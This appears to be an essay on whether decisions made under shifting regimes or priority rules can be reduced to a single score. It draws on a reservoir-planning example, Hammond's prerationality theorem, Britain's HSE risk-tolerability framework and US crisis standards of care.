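The PV-PP framework, a recent proposal, treats ranking by a single score as a special case of a broader selection procedure, which first removes options that fail on whatever has priority in the situation and then uses other considerations to choose among the rest. When all the considerations favor the same option, a single score gives the same answer as this procedure.

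The framework's main example comes from *On the Non-Necessity of Scalar Aggregation in a Bounded Crisis Case*. A squad of soldiers is rescuing a person who depends on them when a grenade lands among them in a narrow passage, three to five seconds from exploding. A soldier could run, order everyone to scatter, drag the person away, take cover or lie on the grenade. The first filter removes responses that nobody could carry out in time, such as scattering or dragging the person clear. The second removes responses that don't continue the rescue, such as taking cover. Only lying on the grenade is left, so the soldier doesn't need to weigh one life against several. If the grenade lands where the squad can get away from it, ordinary movement passes both filters and no one has to die.

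The paper grants that a score can reproduce this outcome and claims only that the score isn't needed to explain it. That may be true of how a soldier thinks in three seconds. But the second filter already contains the judgment that saving the rescue matters more than the soldier's life. If the filter asked whether a response gave the soldier the best chance of survival, it would eliminate lying on the grenade first. The paper answers that the local situation determines what has to be preserved, not a standing preference for groups over individuals. But the situation determines only which responses would save the squad, and someone still has to decide to judge the responses by whether they do.

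The example is also too easy because only one plan passes the filter, so any rule for choosing among the plans that pass would work. Filters give less guidance when no plan passes. If the reservoir manager had to keep the risk below 0.3 per cent, a filter would reject all three plans alike, while a score would still rank X as the least dangerous.

There are two arguments that scores can't replace the framework in general. The first is that a score can't both treat two options as equal at the first stage and separate them at the second. That's true, but a score can still reproduce the final choice, and only the record of the stages is lost. The second is that a score which depends only on consequences can't rank options differently when circumstances change. The reservoir example has the same problem, and adding storage to the score fixes it. Under the proposal, such additions count as importing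 the framework's own structure. The framework is a useful description of how people might organise a decision, but it doesn't add a new reason to think that scoring fails.

### Do people switch rules?

Some evidence suggests that switching between rules describes actual choices well. In *A Random Rule Model*, Seror (2026) predicted the share of people who chose the left-hand gamble in each of 9,831 pairs from a large online dataset. The model contains twelve simple rules. One picks the gamble whose worst payoff is better, another picks the one whose most likely payoff is better, and others are designed to avoid regret or disappointment. Each rule picks left or right, or abstains if it can't separate the two. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) uses only eight rules and calls the worst-payoff rule "safety-first".

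The weight of each rule depends on twelve features of the pair, such as the difference in average payoff. For a pair A with features z(A), rule f has the weight

q_f(A) = exp(α_f + β_f · z(A)) / Σ_g exp(α_g + β_g · z(A)),

where the sum runs over all the rules and the model learns the numbers α and β from the data. The predicted share choosing left is the total weight of the rules that pick left, divided by the total weight of the rules that don't abstain. If rules with a weight of 0.5 pick left, rules with 0.3 pick right and the rest abstain, the prediction is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent.

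Seror trained the model on 90 per cent of the pairs and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. Taking the square root of the mean squared error gives a typical error in percentage points:

| Model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned utility function | 14.9 |
| Any score that depends on one gamble at a time | 13.9 |
| Switching between rules | 10.8 |
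| A flexible mixture of theories | 10.7 |

The second model is the most relevant to scalar evaluation. It scores each gamble with a neural network, without assuming that the score is an average, and still does clearly worse than the switching model. Seror also tested the models on a separate dataset of 180 pairs without retraining them. The switching model's typical error rose only to 12.2 points, while the flexible mixture's rose to 30.7.

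The weights vary with the type of choice. The main regret rule has its highest weight when the gambles are easy to compare and almost none when comparison requires complicated trade-offs. The weights on the most striking difference between payoffs and on inattention both rise with complexity.

About 54 per cent of the total weight falls on two rules that always pick left or always pick right. These represent inattention, though Seror accepts that they may also absorb errors the other rules don't explain. Without them, the typical error is 14.2 points, slightly worse than that of the score that depends on one gamble at a time. The data also combine many people's choices, so we can't tell from them whether individuals switch rules or different people follow different rules, or perhaps even different scores. The weights also change gradually with the features of a pair, whereas a regime has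 a boundary at which one rule replaces another.

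## Planning when the regime can change

A plan made in one regime often takes effect in another. Someone who orders equipment while a reservoir is full may need it during a drought, when they rank their options by a different rule. If the two rules favor different options, the planner may pay for the equipment and then refuse to use it.

### A permit for dry summers

It is spring and storage is well above 40 per cent, so the reservoir manager ranks plans by revenue. The manager thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of a drought, which would bring storage below 40 per cent by summer, and then safety would come first. In summer the manager will choose between X, the safest of the earlier plans, and Z, which earns 10 million more. The regulator allows Z in a normal summer, but in a drought only if the manager bought a 1 million permit in spring.

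| Plan | Revenue, normal summer | Revenue, drought | Risk in a drought | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permit | 10 | 0 | 0.4% | 7.5 |
| Permit, then Z in a drought | 9 | 9 | 2.0% | 9 |
| Permit, then X in a drought | 9 | −1 | 0.4% | 6.5 |

Judged by revenue, the best plan is to buy the permit and use it, so the manager buys it. If the drought comes, the manager puts safety first and chooses X. The final revenue is then 9 or −1 instead of 10 or 0, because the permit cost 1 million whatever the weather and the manager never uses it.

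### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

This manager is naive in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sense. A naive planner sets off on the path that looks best now without asking whether they will stay on it. The encyclopedia's example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. A naive Ulysses would not have himself tied to the mast, and he would never get home.

A sophisticated planner predicts their own later choices and works backwards from them. The real Ulysses knows he won't want to leave the sirens, so he has himself tied to the mast. A sophisticated manager knows the permit would go unused and doesn't buy it. This avoids the loss but gives up the plan the manager ranks first in spring, whose expected revenue is 9 instead of 7.5.

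Foresight doesn't always prevent a sure loss, though. Suppose that Z needs no permit and will go ahead in summer unless the manager switches to X. A contractor offers to lock the schedule for 1 million. Without the lock, the sophisticated manager expects to switch in a drought, which gives an expected revenue of 7.5. With the lock, revenue is 9 in any weather, so the manager pays. But keeping the schedule without buying the lock would have earned 10 in any weather, at the same risk.

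The lock has the same structure as a case in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The agent there prefers A to B, but prefers a gamble between B and C to the same gamble between A and C, which violates independence. The agent starts with the gamble on B, foresees swapping B for A if B comes up, and pays to make the swap impossible. (Here A is X in a drought, B is Z in a drought, and C is Z in a normal summer.)

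One could object that the better plan wasn't really available, since the manager couldn't be relied on to carry it out. Gustafsson answers a similar objection about cyclic preferences by granting that the first choice may be rational but faulting the preferences for making the better plan unavailable.

Sophisticated planners can also have a reason to avoid information. Suppose the safety rule applies only once the gauge shows that storage is below 40 per cent. A manager with Z on the schedule would pay up to 2.5 million in spring to have the gauge removed, since revenue is 10 million if nobody reads the gauge and averages 7.5 million if somebody does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agents who depart from expected utility may pay to avoid free evidence. Buchak defends such payments by separating what is rational to believe from what is rational to do, but that defence is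 hard to extend to a manager who removes a safety gauge.

A resolute planner picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if they would later prefer something else. The resolute manager buys the permit, uses it in the drought and earns 9 in any weather. No other plan in the table does better in both kinds of weather. In general, suppose a planner foresees the whole tree, ranks complete plans by a rule that never puts a plan above one that is better in every branch, and carries out the top-ranked plan. Then no other available plan does better in every branch.

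The resolute manager abandons the safety regime in the drought, accepting a 2 per cent risk when safety was supposed to come first. The drought rule would then apply only to droughts that nobody had planned for. The result also depends on when the manager plans. A resolute manager who made a long-term plan during a drought would carry the safety rule into normal summers and give up 10 million in each.

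Ulysses is a slightly misleading model for this kind of planning. It makes sense for him to overrule his later self because the sirens will distort his judgment. In spring, however, the manager accepts the drought rule as the right rule for droughts, and has no obvious reason to want protection from it.

### Judging each branch by its own rule

The naive manager makes the mistake in spring, when comparing the plans, by counting the 9 million that Z would earn in a drought as a point in the permit's favour, even though revenue isn't what matters most in a drought.

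Suppose the manager instead judges each branch by the rule in force there. In a normal summer, going without a permit earns 10 and either permit plan earns 9. In a drought, going without is safer than buying the permit and choosing Z, and it earns more than buying the permit and choosing X, at the same risk. Going without is therefore better in both branches, so the manager doesn't buy the permit and doesn't regret that in the drought. For the same reason, the manager no longer wants the lock or the removal of the gauge.

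This works without an exchange rate between safety and revenue because one plan is better under both rules. Other purchases are harder to judge. Suppose an emergency pump costs 1 million in spring and would cut the risk of X in a drought from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent. Under the rule for normal summers the pump is a waste of money, but under the rule for droughts it is an improvement, and the manager has to decide before knowing the weather.

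### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, works out the conditions a family of rankings must meet to guide such decisions. He begins with Leonard Savage's example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56, who is tempted to add a radio because the new price of $2,228.41 looks much the same. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio. Buying it would be predictably regrettable, unlike losing a reasonable gamble. The drought permit is like the radio, since a manager already in a drought wouldn't pay anything for it.

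In the formal set-up, there is a finite set of states of the world, such as "drought" and "normal". An event is any non-empty set of states, and each event has its own ranking. The things ranked are plans that assign to each state in the event a lottery over outcomes. The family of rankings is prerational if some way of behaving, in every possible finite decision tree, can be explained as avoiding the consequences that these rankings mark as regrettable. Hammond proves that a family is prerational if and only if it meets three conditions:

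1. Each ranking is complete and transitive.
2. Each ranking satisfies independence.
3. The family satisfies a strict sure-thing principle. If two plans differ only in what they do in one event, they rank in the same order as those parts do under that event's own ranking.

Write (λ, ν) for the plan that gives λ in a drought and ν otherwise. The third condition then requires

(λ, ν) ⪰ (μ, ν) if and only if λ ⪰ μ in the ranking for droughts.

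The principle is strict because it doesn't let the planner give any event zero weight. The naive manager violates it in spring by ranking "Z in a drought" above "X in a drought", with everything else equal, even though the drought ranking puts X above Z.

The theorem adapts one that Hammond proved in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988). His main assumptions are that an agent behaves in any part of a decision tree as it would if that part were the whole tree, and that only the available consequences matter, not how the tree arranges them.

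Neither condition 1 nor condition 2 requires the rankings for different states to resemble each other. The states don't even need to have the same outcomes. If rationing is possible only in a drought, the manager never has to say how bad it would be in a normal summer. This removes part of the difficulty with outcomes that can't occur, such as taking the last apple from a full bowl. But the manager must still be able to rank every combination of a drought lottery and a normal-summer lottery, including combinations that no one is likely to offer.

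### The score returns

Next, Hammond adds continuity, together with the mild requirement that each state have at least three outcomes ranked strictly one above another. The family then meets all the conditions if and only if there is a function v, which assigns a number to each outcome in each state, such that every ranking in the family orders plans by

V = the sum over states s and outcomes y of λₛ(y) · v(s, y),

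where λₛ(y) is the probability of y if the state is s. For an event that contains only some of the states, the sum covers just those states.

For the reservoir, one such score is

0.75 · (revenue in a normal summer) + 0.25 · (revenue in a drought − w · risk in a drought),

with risk in percentage points. As before, w must be above 6.25 for the manager to prefer X to Z in a drought. If w is 10, having no permit scores 6.5, buying one and choosing X scores 5.5, and buying one and choosing Z scores 4. The manager can now decide about the pump as well. It costs 1 and adds 0.25 · 0.2 · w, so it is worth buying only if w is above 20. The drought rule alone didn't determine w. The decision about the pump reveals whether it is above or below 20.

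A planner with this score never wants to abandon a plan when the weather becomes known. The score of a whole plan is the sum of the scores of its branches, so a plan that could be improved in the drought branch wouldn't have been the best plan in spring.

The scores in v are fixed except that we can add a separate constant for each state and multiply all of them by the same positive number. Adding 100 to every drought score changes no choice, so we can't use v to tell whether a drought is worse than a normal summer. But multiplying only the drought scores by 10 can change choices, because a manager who buys equipment before knowing the weather has to weigh gains in a drought against gains in a normal summer. We could rescale the drought scores separately if droughts and normal summers never appeared in the same decision.

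The score, like the choices about money in health and in illness, doesn't separate beliefs from values. To get probabilities, Hammond assumes a single ranking of lotteries over all outcomes that includes each state's ranking. The manager's rankings violate this assumption if an outcome consists only of the revenue and whether the reservoir ran dry, because the manager ranks the same two lotteries one way in a normal summer and the opposite way in a drought.

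Hammond's trees also limit what can mark a regime, because the event changes only when the planner learns something about the world. It doesn't change when the planner acts or when a lottery with known odds is drawn. The manager may switch to a different ranking if a drought empties the reservoir, but if the manager empties it by releasing too much water, the ranking has to stay the same and low storage has to count as part of the outcome.

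### Which condition to give up

If the rankings for different regimes fit together across branches and are continuous, a single score can represent them all, provided the outcomes include the regime. Defenders of regimes who claim that no single score can represent the rankings must therefore reject at least one of these conditions and explain why it is too strong.

Giving up continuity is probably the most respectable way to avoid scoring outcomes with a single number. Hammond himself describes a lexicographic ranking, like Safety First, that is prerational but can't be represented by a single utility function. So a planner can give safety absolute priority without making a choice they could predict they would regret.

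But absolute priority is hard to confine to one regime. Suppose safety has absolute priority in a drought, and plan A is very slightly safer than plan B in a drought, while B earns 50 million more in a normal summer. Suppose also that the manager would trade that 50 million for a larger sum in a drought, say 300 million. Let B′ be B with this exchange made. A and B′ are the same in a normal summer, and A is safer in a drought, so by the sure-thing principle A is better than B′. Since B′ is better than B, A is better than B. The same argument works for any sum in place of the 50 million, so tiny improvements in drought safety outrank any amount of revenue in normal summers too, and the manager has to buy the pump at almost any price. The manager can avoid this conclusion only by holding the implausible view that no sum received in a drought could make up for losing 50 million in a normal summer.

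Rejecting completeness is unlikely to provide another way out. The discussion below the plain-language summary of the 1988 theorems in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) points out that completeness requires almost no extra assumption, because the theorem already assumes that at least one option is always acceptable. Someone who finds two options incomparable and picks either would look just like someone who finds them equally good.

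That's true of a single pair, but the theorem excludes the usual pattern of incomparability. If either career is acceptable, whether or not the lawyer gets the extra 1,000 dollars, then reading "either is acceptable" as "equally good" breaks transitivity. Hammond therefore lists incomparable options among the things his conditions rule out.

### Replies from critics of independence

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay from 2026, argues that independence is like Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for centuries before finding consistent geometries without it. It interprets the 1988 result as showing that independence follows from assuming both that people carry out their plans and that, at each point, they consider only what can still happen. Only the first assumption is needed to avoid exploitation, so we could drop the second and be resolute, as Edward McClennen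 proposed in 1990. On this view, a resolute person follows through on a plan even when another choice would be better at that point, as anyone does who keeps a commitment.

This is right about the logic, because a proof that two assumptions together imply independence doesn't show that every agent who violates independence will lose money. Whether a way of valuing gambles leads to losses depends on how the agent plans, as in the case of the resolute manager with the permit.

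The essay argues that people should evaluate their total exposure, and that if most of a gamble is a large safety net, they can take more risk with the rest. But only one of a gamble's possible outcomes happens. Revenue from a normal summer can't pay for emergency water if there is a drought instead. A reserve fund that exists in both cases would be a real safety net, but then the description of both outcomes should include it.

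The essay also counts foresight as a protection against money pumps. The locked schedule shows that it sometimes isn't.

The main objection to resolute choice is that it asks people to act against their own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if someone cares about honouring earlier plans, their description of the outcomes should include this, and so should their preferences at the time. The objection is especially awkward for regimes. If the resolute manager still ranks X above Z in the drought but chooses Z anyway, the drought rule is in force but has no effect. If the manager no longer ranks X above Z, the rule isn't in force.

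Resolute planners may instead mean that the later "choice" isn't free. This is realistic for many organisations, which can hand the release schedule to a computer in spring. But then the manager has made only one decision, and we still need to know which rule should have guided it.

Ergodicity economics, another proposal in the essay, comes closer to accounting for regimes. Its agent maximises the long-run growth of wealth, and the appropriate score depends on how wealth changes over time. The agent ranks gambles by expected wealth when gains add up and by the expected logarithm of wealth when they compound. For example, a gamble might turn 1,000 dollars into 1,500 or 600 with equal probability. The average is 1,050, so the agent accepts when gains add up. When gains compound, the agent refuses because the expected logarithm falls, since 1,500 · 600 is less than 1,000 · 1,000.

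According to the essay, such an agent is naturally resolute because it chooses a strategy for the whole process and then follows it. That may be true within one environment, where the agent is maximising an expected utility. But an agent that doesn't yet know which environment it will face has to compare dollars in one with logarithms of dollars in the other, and growth rates alone don't determine how to convert between them. The agent is in the same position as the manager deciding about the pump.

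### Paying twice

Someone can pay to switch and later pay to switch back without being exploited. Suppose the manager rents a turbine in spring, pays 1 million to exchange it for a pump when a drought begins, and pays another million to change back in autumn. The manager ends the year with the same turbine and 2 million less, but the pump protected the city in the meantime. Keeping the turbine all year would have saved 2 million but left the city at greater risk, so it wouldn't have been better by the rule in force during the drought.

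Another manager has X scheduled for any drought. In spring the manager pays 1 million to change the schedule to Z, and when the drought comes, pays another million to change it back before any water has flowed under Z. Leaving the schedule alone would have led to the same release of water in every kind of weather and saved at least 1 million, so this is a real exploit. The test for a real exploit is whether some other available plan was better in every branch, judging each branch by its own rule and counting what happened along the way as well as what the planner holds at the end.

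Gustafsson also counts a case as a money pump only if the agent knew the whole decision problem in advance, since losing to someone with better information needn't be a sign of irrationality. A manager who rents a pump because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong has been unlucky. Gustafsson's decision trees also keep preferences constant, so his arguments don't directly apply to someone whose ranking changes between spring and summer, although that person's loss is just as real and as easy to foresee.

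Even a foreseeable loss may not always prove that someone is irrational. Rabinowicz raises this doubt in *Money Pump with Foresight* by comparing people with cyclic preferences to people who violate Reflection, the principle that one's present degrees of belief should agree with those one expects to have later. A persistent bookmaker can exploit the second group too, yet someone who expects to be drunk and overconfident tonight has good reason not to adopt that confidence now.

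Storage that hovers around 40 per cent is a harder case. If it moves between 39.9 and 40.1 every week and the manager swaps the turbine for the pump and back each time, the fees soon exceed any benefit. To avoid this, the manager could enter the safety regime at 40 per cent and leave it only at 45. Which rule applies at 42 per cent would then depend on how storage reached that level. Hammond's conditions permit this if the weather caused the difference, because a different history of weather is a different event, but not if the manager's own releases did.

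## Regimes in safety regulation and emergency medicine

A public authority that changes its rule with the situation has to publish and defend the boundary at which the rule changes, whereas a reservoir manager can keep a 40 per cent boundary private. The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, applies different rules to risks of different sizes. American states let hospitals change how they rank patients when a disaster leaves too few beds, staff or machines.

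### Three regions of risk

HSE first published its tolerability of risk framework for nuclear power stations in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it to all kinds of work.

The document describes three criteria that regulators use. An equity-based criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually expressed as a maximum risk. A utility-based criterion compares, in money, the cost of a precaution with its benefit. A technology-based criterion requires the best controls available.

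HSE thinks none of these works everywhere. Fixed limits often lead regulators to plan for worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. Comparing costs and benefits puts no upper bound on the risk that one person may have to bear. And the best controls available would have furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. The framework therefore combines the three, and a person's yearly risk of death largely decides which one dominates:

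| Region | Workers | Public | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Refuse, whatever the benefits |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk until going further would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually no further demand |

The stricter upper limit protects people outside the workplace who are exposed to a risk for the benefit of society as a whole. An activity in the top region can still go ahead if the operator finds a way to reduce the risk. In the bottom region, inspectors usually don't ask for further improvements, but the law still requires employers to take reasonably practicable precautions.

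The test in the middle region comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so the precaution is still compulsory if the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

### What a precaution is worth

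HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. A chemical plant with 25 years left to run has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people. (Someone certain to die in the explosion would therefore face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, which is in the middle region.) In 2003 prices, HSE values the prevention of one death at £1,336,800. Eliminating the explosion would prevent deaths worth

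20 · £1,336,800 · 1/100,000 · 25 = £6,684.

The explosion would also injure 340 people, 40 of them permanently, and preventing those injuries adds about £2,600. The total benefit is £9,283.

This is surprisingly little for a disaster on that scale, but the chance of an explosion during the plant's whole life is only about 1 in 4,000. The value of preventing a death reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, and isn't a price for anybody's life. HSE's earlier figure of £1 million meant that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

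The company then multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, and a cost above the result counts as grossly disproportionate. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. At a factor of 10, it would have to fit a £60,000 valve that eliminated the risk, but could refuse a £200,000 redesign. At a factor of 3, the limit would be about £28,000, and it could refuse the valve too.

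A lot therefore depends on the factor, but HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures given to the Sizewell inquiry: up to 3 for workers, 2 for members of the public at low risk, and 10 for those at high risk. The factor rises with the risk because the courts have held that cost should count for less when the risk is greater.

### A score with a ceiling

The middle region already works by scalar evaluation. If V is the value of preventing a death and k is the disproportion factor, the employer minimises

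cost of precautions + k · V · expected deaths.

Injuries would add similar terms. Since k rises with the risk, this is much like the reservoir manager's score, in which the weight on safety rises as storage falls. So if any part of the framework can't be reduced to a single score, it should be the top region.

Suppose a process earns £1 million a year and employs ten people, each with a yearly risk of death of 1.1 in 1,000. Nobody can make it safer. The expected 0.011 deaths a year are valued at about £147,000, even with a factor of 10, so the formula above easily justifies running the process, but HSE would refuse it. Suppose a second process employs 1,000 people, each with a yearly risk of 0.9 in 1,000. It will kill about one person a year, but because each worker's risk is below the limit, it could continue if the cost of every remaining precaution were grossly disproportionate.

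No score that depends only on money and expected deaths can produce both verdicts. But the limit exists to protect each individual, and a score can account for this by adding a penalty of, say, £1 billion for every person whose risk exceeds it. As with the ferry crossings, a large enough weight gives the same verdicts as a rule for any known list of activities.

HSE's exceptions also make the ceiling look more like a very heavy weight on risk than an absolute prohibition. HSE allows an activity to stay in the top region for "exceptional reasons", and accepts that emergency services may enter that region briefly to save lives. It adds that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war.

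The ceiling of 1 in 1,000 seldom affects decisions. In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry, 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services, all far below the ceiling. HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite", partly because public concern usually determines the decision first. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although the historical risk was low and licensing is normally used for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants.

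HSE has set few numerical limits for public concern. Under one of them, an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. For most other hazards, nobody has stated in advance the point at which public concern becomes decisive, so the framework is a less pure example of regimes than it appears in its diagram.

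### Gaming and softening the limits

An employer could meet a limit on individual risk by dividing a dangerous job among more workers, without reducing the expected number of deaths. If a job carries a yearly risk of death of 2 in 1,000, four people could each do it for three months and face a risk of 0.5 in 1,000. HSE prevents this by assessing a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone who does the job all year, so rotating the real workers doesn't change the assessed risk.

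Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two risk limits, with a band between them, to avoid a sudden switch in its advice on new housing near chemical plants. In most cases, it advises against significant developments if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, and doesn't object on safety grounds if the risk would be below 1 in a million. In between, it looks more closely at the size of the development and how vulnerable the residents are. This middle band prevents a small error in the risk estimate from turning a clear yes into a clear no, but it also brings back the case-by-case judgment that fixed limits were supposed to replace.

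Fixed limits have the advantage of being predictable. British policy on siting nuclear power stations still includes a pass-or-fail test of the surrounding population. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026), planners draw circles around the site, out to 30 kilometres, and divide them into twelve slices. They give more weight to people who live closer, then compare the results with benchmarks equivalent to 5,000 people per square kilometre in any slice and 1,000 across each full circle. The nuclear industry dislikes the test, but the law firm grants that it gives developers certainty, which a general weighing of population against other factors wouldn't.

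### When a boundary becomes a target

The lower boundary has caused more trouble than the upper one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, converts it into a dose of radiation. Its model assumes that each sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of death, and that smaller doses add proportionally less. A risk of 1 in a million then corresponds to

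0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

Inspectors should stop pressing for improvements in normal operation once the radiation dose is down to about 0.02 millisieverts. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent report for the government, found that inspectors and companies treat this level as a target they have to reach. A passenger on a single transatlantic flight receives about 0.08 millisieverts, four times as much. The Taskforce argues that chasing such targets makes nuclear power more expensive without making anyone meaningfully safer.

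It also compares the target with the 2.7 millisieverts that the average person in Britain receives each year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. This comparison is less persuasive, since people's exposure to a natural risk doesn't show that a company may add one of similar size. Under ONR's model, 2.7 millisieverts carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400, which would be unacceptable if a power station imposed it on the public.

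There is stronger evidence that the boundary moves for the wrong reasons. ONR's predecessor lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the harm per dose had barely changed. If every improvement by the industry becomes the next standard, the boundary no longer marks the point where a risk is too small to matter.

Good practice can become a rigid rule in the same way. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for a reactor with its fuel pool on an upper deck, some inspectors objected that Sizewell B, a different design, never lifted fuel more than 30 centimetres. One suggested alternative needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much time and money had been spent.

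The Taskforce wants the government to define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry, because the definition depends on how society values the industry's benefits and risks. It also recommends treating risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as low enough unless there are strong reasons not to. At present, the same legal duty applies on both sides of this lower boundary, and only the inspectors' attention changes. The recommendation would make crossing the boundary closer to a real change of rule.

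The Taskforce also recommended replacing gross disproportion with ordinary proportionality. With a factor of 1, the chemical company would have to spend only about £9,300. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, supports this change by citing a 2011 case in which Britain's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the law. Nail's law firm had proposed the new wording to the Taskforce.

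The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. It also promised that an expert panel would clarify the three regions for the industry by June, without changing the framework. According to *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026), a think tank found in September that some of the promised risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

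These disputes count in favour of published boundaries as well as against them. Critics can object to 0.02 millisieverts because ONR published the figure and explained where it came from. They would find it harder to object to a weight hidden in a company's calculations.

### More lives for the same money

Economists have a more basic objection to the framework. With a disproportion factor of 10, a company may have to pay up to £13.4 million to prevent one expected death among people at high risk. With a factor of 2, it has to pay at most £2.7 million to prevent one among people at low risk. A regulator could therefore require a £13 million precaution that prevents one death in the first group, but not require several £3 million precautions that would each prevent one death in the second. Spending the £13 million on the second group would prevent four deaths.

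The objection applies across government too. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public*, a guide for officials, recommends that departments make more use of evidence-based values for preventing deaths. It says this is likely to increase spending on safety in some areas and reduce it where the benefits don't justify the costs.

One of the regulators' replies is that different values needn't be inconsistent. In 2001, HSE doubled its figure for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them. An economist could accept this reason in principle, but it doesn't explain why preventing the same kind of death should be worth five times as much for people at higher risk.

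Another reply is that estimates of rare accidents are unreliable, so we should lean towards safety. HSE warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. But then the extra weight given to safety should depend on how uncertain the estimate is, and high risk estimates aren't always uncertain.

A third reply is that if a chemical company saves £13 million on its plant, the money goes to its shareholders and not to somebody else's precautions. HSE similarly says that a railway operator needn't consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, because the operator controls only its fares and the wider effects are a matter for the government. This reply is good for private firms but weaker when the public pays for both the plant and the other precautions. The Taskforce points out that one reactor at Hinkley Point could prevent 4.8 million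 tonnes of carbon emissions a year, and that regulators can't consider the effects of burning gas instead when they make individual decisions.

The remaining argument is fairness, which is HSE's stated reason for having an upper limit. People who already bear an unusually high risk may have a stronger claim to protection than people who bear a small one, even if helping them saves fewer lives. This seems right for someone near the 1 in 1,000 limit, but it justifies giving their safety extra weight, which a single score can do. Anyone who accepts the argument should also say how many additional deaths elsewhere they would accept for fairness. The disproportion factor sets that number implicitly.

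### Conventional, contingency and crisis care

In American emergency medicine, a public declaration changes the regime. The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, set out the system in a 2009 letter report and a longer report in 2012. In conventional care, a hospital uses its normal space, staff and supplies. In contingency care, it improvises, for example by treating intensive-care patients in a surgical recovery room, but the care is functionally equivalent to usual care. In crisis care, the hospital can no longer provide equivalent care and does the best it can for all its patients with what it has.

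Doctors normally treat the most urgent cases first, and a patient on a ventilator keeps it for as long as it helps and the patient wants it. Under a typical crisis plan, a triage team that isn't treating the patients ranks them by chance of survival. Some plans also let the team move a ventilator from a patient who is getting worse to one with better prospects.

The 2009 report defines crisis standards as a change that a state government formally declares. The declaration gives health workers legal protection for decisions that might otherwise look like negligence. It ends when the state withdraws it, which should happen once hospitals can give functionally equivalent care again.

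Idaho made such a declaration during the COVID-19 pandemic. In September 2021, its health department activated crisis standards for hospitals in the north of the state, where one hospital had turned a conference centre into a ward. About a week later, it extended the standards statewide at the request of a large hospital group. The department ended the declaration for most of the state in late November and for the north in December. Which regime applied to a patient therefore depended on the hospital's location as well as the date.

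### Could hospitals always maximise survival?

It may seem that hospitals could always follow the rule of saving as many patients as possible. Ranking patients would then affect who gets a ventilator only during a shortage, much as the driver's penalty for running out of fuel has no effect when the tank is full.

But shortages also happen on ordinary nights. Suppose a small hospital has just given its only free ventilator to patient A, who has a 30 per cent chance of survival with it. Patient B then arrives with an 80 per cent chance, and a snowstorm prevents any transfer. Each will die without the ventilator. Maximising survival means moving it from A to B, but a hospital in conventional care would normally leave it with A.

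We can still find a score that fits if we count the wrong of taking away A's ventilator as 0.6 lives in normal times and as nothing in a declared crisis. Switching then scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 in normal times, less than the 0.3 for leaving A alone, and 0.8 in a crisis. This score is another redescription, because it depends on whether the state has declared a crisis.

The declaration is still worth having because it assures patients that, on an ordinary night, no one will take away their treatment because another patient has better odds. It also requires an identifiable official to decide in public when that assurance ends. A doctor who privately adjusted the 0.6 as the ward filled up might make the same choices, but patients wouldn't know what to expect and nobody could hold the doctor responsible for the change.

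### Disputes over the ranking

Most of the arguments during the pandemic were about how hospitals would rank patients once the regime changed. A 2010 plan in Alabama had suggested that people with severe intellectual disabilities might be poor candidates for ventilators. After disability groups complained, the federal health department's civil rights office announced in April 2020 that Alabama had withdrawn the plan. Other states later revised their plans after similar complaints.

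Replacing such exclusions with a number didn't end the dispute. Many plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, with higher scores for worse function. The brain's score is based on a 15-point scale of responsiveness, in which speech contributes 1 to 5 points. A fully alert patient who has never been able to speak may get only 11 out of 15, which adds 2 points to their SOFA score. If a plan puts scores below 6 in the first group and scores from 6 to 8 in the second, a patient with 5 points from other organs drops to the second group because of a disability unrelated to their chances of survival. Later plans often included instructions for triage teams to correct for this.

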